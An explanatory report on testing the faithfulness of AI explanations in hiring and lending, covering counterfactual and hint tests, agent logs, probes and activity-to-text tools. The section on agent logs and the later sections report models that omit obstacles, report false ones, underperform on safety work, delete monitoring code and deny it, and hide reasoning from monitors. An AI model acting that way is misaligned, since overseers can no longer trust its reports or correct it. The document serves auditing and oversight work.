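A feature attribution divides a number among inputs. In a 3,000-word job application, the inputs would be the words, and few of them matter individually. If the application mentions a nursing degree three times, removing one mention may change nothing. Removing many words at once leaves broken sentences unlike anything the model normally reads. The impossible credit records have the same problem.

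The method is also expensive. Providers charge by the token (a word or part of a word), and an application of this length has about 4,000. Trying 2,048 combinations, as in the KernelSHAP illustration, would use about 8 million tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million, one explanation would cost about $8. Buyers usually can't see a purchased model's internals, which rules out gradient methods. Some providers also return only text, without the probabilities that an attribution method would divide among the parts of the input.

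Organisations therefore rely on other evidence, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons, written when someone asks why | Claims about the decision that the organisation can test | That these reasons produced the decision |
| Chain of thought | Steps the model wrote out, including some that the final answer omits | Everything that influenced the answer |
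| Source citations | Where to check a factual statement | That the model relied on the source |
| Log of an agent's actions | What the agent did and what failed | Why the agent did it |

When a recruiter asks a language model to explain its recommendation, the model writes new text based on the application and its earlier answer. The reason it gives may be plausible but have played no part in the recommendation, so readers can easily mistake it for a record of the decision. Researchers often treat the chain of thought as an explanation too. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way to make models interpretable. Among medical AI papers, the share was 16 of 42.

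### Changing one part of the input

The most direct test is to change one fact in the application, run the model again, and check whether the recommendation changes and whether the stated reasons mention that fact. Anyone who can query the model can run this test.

In one example from *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and personality. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations in either version mentioned gender.

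They turned this into a score by changing each fact in a question separately:

$$F(x) = \text{Corr}_m\bigl(\text{CE}_m,\ \text{EE}_m\bigr)$$

Here $\text{CE}_m$ is how far changing fact *m* shifts the model's answers, and $\text{EE}_m$ is the share of explanations that present *m* as an influence. The correlation is high when the explanations mostly cite the facts that affect the answers. On questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored higher than the more capable GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a buyer can't assume that a more capable model gives more faithful explanations.

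This approach still requires somebody to think of the facts worth changing. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates that step. A language model reads 30 sample cases and suggests factors that might affect decisions. Software then writes two versions of each case, one with the factor and one without, and compares the decisions. It reports a factor if the decisions shift significantly in one direction and the reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Reasoning that only repeats the fact doesn't count as citing it.

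One study tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one version and said creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. A loan officer who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to doubt it.

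### A worked example with 200 applications

Suppose the employer takes 200 application summaries and changes only the home address, from a nearby town to one an hour away. The recommendation changes for 30 applicants. In 9 of those cases, the address or the commute appears among the stated reasons for at least one version, so the disclosure rate is 9/30, or 30%. The rate excludes the other 170 cases because changing the address had no visible effect on the recommendation.

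With only 30 cases, the rate is imprecise. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is 0.3, *n* is 30 and *z* is 1.96. This gives a 95% interval of about 17% to 48%. Even at the top of that range, the reasons omit the address more often than they mention it, so a recruiter can't conclude from their silence that the address played no part. To narrow the margin to about 10 points either way, the employer would need around 81 changed recommendations, and therefore about 540 summaries.

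Some of the 30 changes may be unrelated to the address, because a language model can give different answers to identical text. The employer should also run the unchanged summaries twice. If 8 of the 200 recommendations differ between the two runs, about 8 of the 30 changes could be due to chance, and the true disclosure rate could be as high as 9 out of 22, or 41%.

Noise should change recommendations equally often in both directions, so the direction of the changes helps to separate an effect from noise. Suppose the longer commute changed 22 recommendations from "interview" to "reject" and 8 the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a gap at least that large would occur only 1.6% of the time. That would be convincing if the address were the only field tested. An employer that tests ten fields should require 0.5% or less for each, because at least one of the ten could easily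 look significant by chance.

The recruiter can also check how often the stated reasons cite the address in the 170 cases where the recommendation didn't change. Suppose they cite it in 60 of them, or 35%. That would be slightly more often than in the cases where the recommendation did change, so the recruiter could infer almost nothing from a mention about whether the address mattered.

This test may produce few changed recommendations to study when the altered fact is the applicant's race or sex. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) found that proprietary models react much less to demographic changes, probably because their providers trained them to. If only 4 of 200 recommendations change, the employer learns that the effect is small but learns very little about whether the model discloses it.

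### Planting a hint

A hint test adds something to the input that should not affect the answer. The tester asks a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and keeps the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. The disclosure rate is the share of those cases where the model's reasoning mentions the hint. An employer could add a note that the hiring manager likes a weak candidate and see whether the model's reasons mention the note.

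*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, which used six types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so length is not a sign of openness. When further training rewarded models for using hints, they used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

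Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download), several released in late 2025 or early 2026. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints, and switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. They disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The number of parameters a model uses for each token explained very little of the difference between models.

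Disclosure also depended on the type of hint and on which judge was used. The table gives results from two automatic judges applied to the same reasoning texts.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword search, then a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
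| An answer key in the question's hidden data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The grading system expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| "Unauthorised access to the answer key shows this" | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The judges differ most when the hint is a professor's opinion. A keyword search accepts any mention of that opinion, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A model that writes "the professor thinks B, but I will work it out myself" and then chooses B would satisfy only the keyword search. A vendor's disclosure rate therefore means little unless the vendor also provides the hints and the judging rule. Differences in hints and judging rules also make it hard to say whether disclosure has improved since Anthropic's study. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, but Young used more explicit hints, and the model may have changed.

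In a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the admission, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a buyer who sees only the final answer has much weaker evidence than one who sees the full chain of thought.

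Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting a hint doesn't by itself make a chain of thought unfaithful, because it can leave out one influence and still contain steps that helped to produce the answer. This is a fair objection to using hint tests as a general measure of faithfulness, but it matters less to an employer who wants to know whether a manager's note swayed the recommendation.

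### Whether tests of stated reasons can be trusted

Researchers have proposed many other ways to score a written explanation, and these need checking just as metrics for prediction models do. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests them on cases where the faithful explanation is known in advance. It alters a language model so that one version treats Berlin as the capital of France and another treats London as the capital. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is faithful to the first version but not to the second, so a good metric should give it a higher score for the first.

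The results varied with the task and the model. The best metric overall, Filler Tokens, replaces the reasoning with dots and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. It ranked the faithful explanation higher between 56% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was the only metric that reliably beat guessing on all four tasks with both models.

Filler Tokens is less useful to a buyer than these figures suggest, because it needs the probability the model gives its answer. When the researchers recorded only whether the answer changed, which is all that many buyers can observe, Filler Tokens did no better than guessing. They left a Shapley-based metric out of their tests on larger models because it ran too slowly. The main experiments used small models and researcher-written explanations, and the alterations to the models' knowledge didn't always work. Even so,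 a buyer should be sceptical of a single faithfulness score for written explanations. The results of changing an input are easier to interpret because they concern a specific fact.

### Testing an explanation claim by claim

An organisation can also test an explanation before anyone reads it. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, FAX, for cases where a language model writes explanations of another model. The language model runs explanation methods such as SHAP and drafts an answer. It then splits the draft into separate claims and marks those that rest only on an approximate method or on its own general knowledge. It plans up to three tests for each marked claim, which involve changing the input and querying the model being explained. It removes or rewrites the claims that fail, and omits or qualifies those that the tests can't settle.

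In the loan example, a language model that read the Shapley values might write, "Missed payments were a major reason, and clearing them would have led to approval." FAX would remove this claim, because resetting missed payments gives a score of 3.5, which is still a refusal. It would keep the same claim about high debt, because resetting debt lowers the score to 2, which is low enough for approval.

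Kim and colleagues tested FAX on three models trained to play a computer game with different goals. A separate language model read each explanation and predicted what the game-playing model would do in altered situations, and the researchers then ran the game-playing model to check the predictions. The predictions were right 46% of the time with FAX and 20% with the best alternative. Explanations written without tests were just as fluent, but a version that only reflected on its draft and rewrote it reached 18%, so the improvement came from the tests.

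FAX showed no such advantage on three familiar tabular datasets, including German credit data. It scored 0.70, and a language model with no access to any explanation method scored 0.74. The language model could apparently guess how a credit or diabetes model behaves from general knowledge. When the researchers removed each model's most important input and retrained it, the guesses got worse, while FAX scored 0.71. A lender could run the same test to check whether a vendor's explanations describe the vendor's own model or just credit models in general.

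Even with FAX, more than half of the predictions in the game were wrong. The evaluation derived its tests from each explanation, so the tests may have been easier for explanations that made a few simple claims. Nobody checked whether the explanations helped people, and all the language models came from one family. FAX also used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the same system without the tests. Because FAX starts from the claims in the draft, it can miss an influence that the draft doesn't mention.

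The employer could apply the same idea to its recruitment model, although Kim and colleagues didn't test this use. If the stated reason for a rejection is "no management experience", the employer can add two years of management experience to the application and run the model again. If the model still recommends rejection, the lack of experience didn't decide the case, though it may have counted against the applicant.

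### Checking citations

A language model can attach a source to each statement, for example by pointing to the page of a CV that gives an applicant's work history. Checking these citations takes four steps:

1. Split the answer into separate factual claims, because one sentence may contain several.
2. Open each cited source and confirm that the passage exists.
3. Decide whether the passage supports the whole claim, including its numbers, dates and qualifications.
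4. List the claims that needed a citation and didn't get one.

The employer should report both the share of citations that support their claims and the share of claims that have a supporting citation, because either rate alone can hide a problem. Suppose an answer makes ten factual claims and cites a source for eight of them, and six of those citations support their claims. The first rate is then 75%, but the second is only 60%. A model could raise the first rate by citing sources only for the claims that are easiest to support.

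Another language model can check the citations first, but a person should check a sample of its verdicts, including some of the citations it accepted. A checker can easily accept a passage about an applicant who "assisted with" a project as support for "led the project".

Even an accurate citation doesn't show why a model made a recommendation. The model may correctly cite a CV as showing three years' experience but have rejected the applicant because of their address. Or it may have reached its conclusion first and found a supporting passage afterwards. To test whether the model relied on a source, the employer can change the source and run the model again. For example, if the model says it rejected an applicant because the job description requires five years' experience, the employer can change the requirement to two.

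### Comparing an agent's report with its log

An agent can open files, send messages and change records, so the organisation needs to know what it did as well as why. Suppose a recruitment agent reports, "I reviewed all 200 applications and shortlisted 20," but the log shows that it opened 188 files and got an error message for the other 12. The report is false, and 12 applicants were not considered for the shortlist.

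A reviewer should compare the report and the log in both directions. The reviewer looks for a log entry behind each claim in the report, such as "reviewed", "checked" or "sent". The reviewer also lists every error, refused permission, deletion and outgoing message in the log and checks whether the report mentions the ones that matter, because only this second check reliably finds omissions.

A buyer can't assume that a newer model will report its work more completely. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its new GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended. But they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, according to the system card (OpenAI's safety report on the models) quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

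Agents also make false statements about obstacles and their own actions. During safety research tasks, GPT-6 Astra reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself, according to OpenAI researchers quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026). In most of the sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform. In another internal test, the model deleted monitoring code from a software project and denied it when engineers asked, as the Turkish magazine Ekonomist reported in *OpenAI testlerinde şok davranış* (2026).

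The last case shows why the agent must not be able to write, edit or delete its own log. A log written by the agent is just the agent's own account, like the reasons it states. The software that carries out the agent's actions should record each one, with its inputs, result and time, and store the record where the agent can't reach it.

The employer could measure how often the agent's reports omit problems by giving it, for example, 60 test tasks and making one necessary file unavailable in each. If 6 of the reports fail to mention the missing file, the omission rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 20%. The reviewer can use the log to confirm that the agent encountered the problem. But the log can't show how the agent used what it read, so an entry showing that it opened a CV isn't evidence that the CV affected the shortlist.

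### When reasoning text is useful evidence

Although stated reasons often omit influences, they still contain real information about the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with a version of forward simulation. A language model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

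$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the score is 9 out of a possible 30 points, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain information specific to the model, in addition to a plausible account of the case.

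However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Explanations can therefore be useful on average and still be badly wrong about a particular case.

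Reasoning text is most useful when the model needs to write it out to solve the problem. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that models' reasoning was almost always faithful when a task was too complex to do without it. A recommendation to interview someone probably doesn't meet this condition, because a model can make it without working through any steps. Checking whether an applicant's work history satisfies six licensing rules is more likely to meet it.

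The reader also needs the original reasoning, because a provider's summary may leave out the one sentence that matters. Even the original reasoning can be inconsistent on ordinary questions with no planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but still not entirely so.

A further condition is that the model doesn't adjust its reasoning for whoever is reading it, and this has become harder to assume. When OpenAI told its models to change how they wrote their reasoning, GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9% of the time and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, with chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens (Financial Express, *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, 2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of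 thought, and can sometimes evade monitors that read this text. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the model broke safety restrictions less often overall. But an employer that measured disclosure on last year's model can't assume the result still holds, and should repeat the input-change and hint tests whenever the provider changes the model.

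Reasoning text is much better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If a chain of thought gives an applicant's age as a reason for rejection, the employer should stop and investigate. If it doesn't mention age, the employer still has to test for this by changing the age and running the model again. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. They could, for example, examine the model's internal activity.

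## Tools that read the internal workings of language models

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. Activations change with every input, whereas the model's parameters stay fixed after training. Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can record its activations. They can also alter the activations partway through a calculation and see whether the output changes, which is the main way to test a claim about what the activations mean.

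Four techniques make this activity easier to interpret, and all of them need access to the model's internals.

| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activity from examples that people have labelled | A score for one property | Seconds to train on an ordinary computer, after recording the activity |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activity from a very large amount of unlabelled text | A list of active "features", which somebody still has to name | Heavy to train, cheap to run |
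| Attribution graph | One prompt and its answer, plus features or neurons to trace | A diagram of which features influenced which | Gradient calculations for each answer, plus a researcher's time |
| Activity-to-text tool | The activity at one token | A few short paragraphs | Days on many GPUs to train, and hundreds of words of output per token read |

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in a model's activity. Suppose the employer wants to catch reports in which its recruitment agent hides a problem, such as files it couldn't open. It takes reports that it has already compared with the log, records the activity *h* at the end of each one, and fits

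$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where *p* is the estimated chance that the report hides a problem. Training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best separate the two kinds of report. The weights define a direction, and the probe measures how far the activity points that way. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide to the field, calls this "the dumbest possible technique", but it is often hard to beat.

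The employer has to test the probe on reports it wasn't trained on. If the activity for each report consists of 5,000 numbers and there are only 1,000 reports, some set of weights will almost always separate the reports perfectly by label, even if the labels are random.

Companies already use internal signals in this way. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a startup that specialises in reading models' internals, describes probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a good score instead of doing its task. According to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, notes on an interview with two Goodfire employees, the Japanese company Rakuten uses internal signals to spot personal data and avoid passing it on.

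A probe can be accurate even if the model never uses the information it detects. If an application states the applicant's age, a probe can probably recover the age from the activity, whether or not it affected the recommendation. To find out, the employer can remove the probe's direction from the activity and let the model continue:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

Here $\hat w$ is *w* scaled to length 1. If the activity were the two numbers (4, 2) and the direction were (0.6, 0.8), the result would be (1.6, −1.2), which the probe's weights would score as 0, the same as neutral activity. If removing the direction changes the recommendation, the employer should check that removing a random direction of the same size doesn't also change it, since any damage to the activity can alter an answer. If removing the probe's direction doesn't change the recommendation, the applicant's age may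 still be represented elsewhere in the model.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports a similar test by Anthropic researchers on Claude Opus 4.6. They compared the model's activity on two matched prompts, one of which stated that it was being tested, and treated the difference as a direction for "this is a test". In three safety tests where the unaltered model showed signs of suspecting a test, subtracting more of this direction from the model's activity steadily reduced those signs, including in what the model wrote.

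### How many of a probe's alarms are right

Suppose the probe catches 95% of the reports that hide a problem and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. This sounds accurate, but the share of alarms that are right also depends on how common bad reports are:

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{0.95\,q}{0.95\,q + 0.02\,(1-q)}$$

where *q* is the share of all reports that are bad. If 1% are bad, 10,000 reports include 100 bad ones, of which the probe catches 95. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 honest reports, so only 95 of its 293 alarms are right.

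| Share of reports that are bad | Alarms per 10,000 reports | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,130 | 84% |
| 1% | 293 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 209 | 5% |

A probe like this is still useful for choosing which reports to check. If comparing a report with its log takes five minutes, checking the 293 flagged reports would take about 24 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000. But the employer shouldn't automatically block the agent's work because of a single alarm, since two out of three alarms would be false.

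Catching more bad reports would hardly increase the share of alarms that are right. For 90% of alarms to be right when 1% of reports are bad, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, the employer would need to run the probe on about 3,000 honest reports without a false alarm. A second check on the flagged reports is easier to arrange. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 90 of the 94 remaining alarms would be right, although the two checks together would miss 10 bad reports instead of 5. Two probes on the same activity are unlikely to be independent, so the second check should use different evidence, such as the log.

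### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what somebody has thought to look for, whereas sparse autoencoders are meant to list whatever concepts are present. Researchers developed them because individual neurons, the simplest units to study, seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons.

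A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rebuilds the activity from a few parts. In a common version,

$$f = \max(0,\ W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d, \qquad \text{loss} = \|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j$$

The list *f* gives the strength of each feature, and $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activity. Training adjusts the weights *W* and constants *b* to reduce the loss. The first part of the loss rewards accurate rebuilding, and the penalty λ pushes most features to zero, so only a few are active at once. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and names the feature. If the name is "chocolate in recipes", a researcher can test the name by suppressing the feature and checking whether the model stops adding chocolate to recipes.

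These features have often been disappointing in practical use. According to the Goodfire interview notes, they sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on the raw activity at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature named "God" might respond to text with no logical connection to religion. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, and in December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems.

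These tools can also lead researchers to find meaning where there is none. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named their paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, after a study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses, because the standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons. They point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even tests that alter the activity can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The remedy resembles the randomisation checks for image explanations. An employer that trains a probe should also train one on a scrambled copy of the model, and a simple classifier on the text alone. If either works as well, the probe has probably found something in the wording of the reports, and its success is little evidence of what the model learned.

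### The 2026 findings about single neurons

The case for sparse autoencoders depends on neurons being hard to understand, which several researchers questioned in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing a computation takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. Anyone tracing how a model produced an answer may therefore not need to train an autoencoder.

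Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) goes further. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped establish the older view while at OpenAI. He now argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both. In his account, a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. For example, one language-model neuron responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

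His 2023 project could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For the newer Qwen3-32B, he treats each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". In a preliminary audit, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against presenting this as a rise from 1.7% to 90%, because the two numbers don't measure the same thing.

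With 500 neurons, the sampling error on the 70% is only about four percentage points. The definition of "one meaning" matters much more. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines it too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed.

Naming neurons also falls far short of explaining decisions. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, according to the news story *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026). Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since a researcher might have a good label for most neurons and still be unable to say how thousands of them combined to reject an applicant. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. If it is correct, it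 will make internal tools cheaper to build, but employers can't yet use it to explain any particular recommendation.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph tries to show how the parts combine. It covers one answer, and its points are the features or neurons that were active. An arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* shows roughly how much *s* contributed to *t*:

$$\text{effect}_{s\to t} \approx a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

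Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the strengths of the two features. If *s* has a strength of 2 and each extra unit of it raises *t* by 1.5, the arrow gets a value of 3. The software removes weak arrows so that a person can read the rest.

A graph of the connections between a model's features can easily become too large to read. Dunefsky and Chlenski explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a sparse autoencoder's feature usually combines a huge number of neurons, each of which responds nonlinearly to its inputs. Their alternative, a transcoder, learns to imitate a whole layer using only a few active features at a time, which makes the connections between features easier to trace.

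Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to investigate a misleading report by Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model processed the problem, before it called the tool. Both this feature and one for the tool's "ends in 92" influenced the final answer, but the first had more influence. The model had apparently computed the answer before calling the tool and relied on that.

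An agent's log would show that the tool returned 492, but not why the model did not use that result. The graph suggests a reason, though its arrows are gradient estimates, which can be wrong where a response has levelled off. The direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature and check whether the model then outputs 492.

### Translating activity into text

Graphs and feature lists take a specialist to read. Activity-to-text tools describe the activity in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's version, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activity at one token and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recreate the activity. Training rewards both for a close match, which they measure as

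$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $\hat h$ is the recreated activity and $\bar h$ the average activity. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The copies first learn from summaries that another Claude model wrote, which gets them to about 0.3 or 0.4. Further training brought them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

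A description can score well without being true or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested the descriptions by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and at the end of that line the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference, Δ, to the model's real activity:

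$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", but the edit succeeded only about half the time. In another test, the model was told in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and it gave even numbers to a user who had asked for an odd one. Editing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd numbers than a random change to the activity did. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme test because the edit didn't include the new answer. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to recur in the public version of the model.

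The descriptions can help researchers form hypotheses about a fault. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

But the descriptions also contain many false statements. One wrongly stated that the text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. These checks cover only statements about the text, and false statements about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch.

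### Results against simpler methods

The most demanding test of NLAs was a simulated audit. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed the program grading it in training would score highly, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An automated auditor had to discover the underlying motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without seeing the training data, auditors succeeded 12–15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other internal tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. NLAs clearly improved the results, but at least 85% of the audits that used them still failed.

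Simpler methods sometimes did as well as NLAs or better. When the auditor could search the text used in the model's initial training, which contained the planted documents, it did well by searching alone, and NLAs added nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also adapted NLAs to answer specific questions about the model's internal activity. Another tool, first trained only to reproduce the words before the chosen token, needed less compute and was often about as accurate. Rewording a question could shift either tool's scores by 10%.

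NLAs looked better at detecting whether a model suspected it was being tested. In a coding test of destructive actions, they found signs of suspicion in 16% of cases, although the model never wrote that it was suspicious. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%. But in a test that tempted the model to blackmail someone, reading the model's responses revealed more suspicion than the NLAs did, partly because the researchers translated only 50 tokens of each long response.

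### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining networks completely had proved difficult, while translating their activity into text was proving workable.

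Newer models also prompted the change. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its chain of thought could reveal less. Anthropic also has to investigate actual misconduct by its models, including attacks on real computer systems, and these investigations often depend on knowing what the model was representing internally when it acted.

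Anthropic now uses the output of text-translation tools in monitors that it runs on its deployed models, but the team says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. The false statements and audit results above suggest why. A deployer should not treat any vendor's internal monitor as a primary defence yet either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

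### What a deployer can do and what only the provider can do

| Task | Open-weight model that the employer runs | Closed model that it rents |
|---|---|---|
| Record or alter the internal activity | Employer | Provider only |
| Train a probe for reports that hide a problem | Employer | Provider only, perhaps with the employer's examples |
| Translate activity into text | Employer, for models with a released tool | Provider only |
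| Change the input and run the model again | Employer | Employer |
| Compare the agent's reports with the log | Employer | Employer |

An employer with an open-weight model should start with a probe, the cheapest option and the easiest to test. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at the usual precision and fits on one large GPU. The employer can also use a "lens" to explore what the model represents before deciding what to look for. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one that converts the activity at each layer into a list of related words with a single multiplication. They have released the code, along with an online demonstration for the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, but ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

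Anthropic has released its NLA training code, along with ready-made NLAs for several open models. Using one of these is much easier than training one. For Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,700 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. An NLA produces about 500 tokens of description for every token it reads, so a job application of 4,000 tokens would produce 2 million. The employer should therefore run it on only a few dozen tokens around the recommendation. If the employer has trained the model further on its own data, a released NLA may still work, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't study this carefully.

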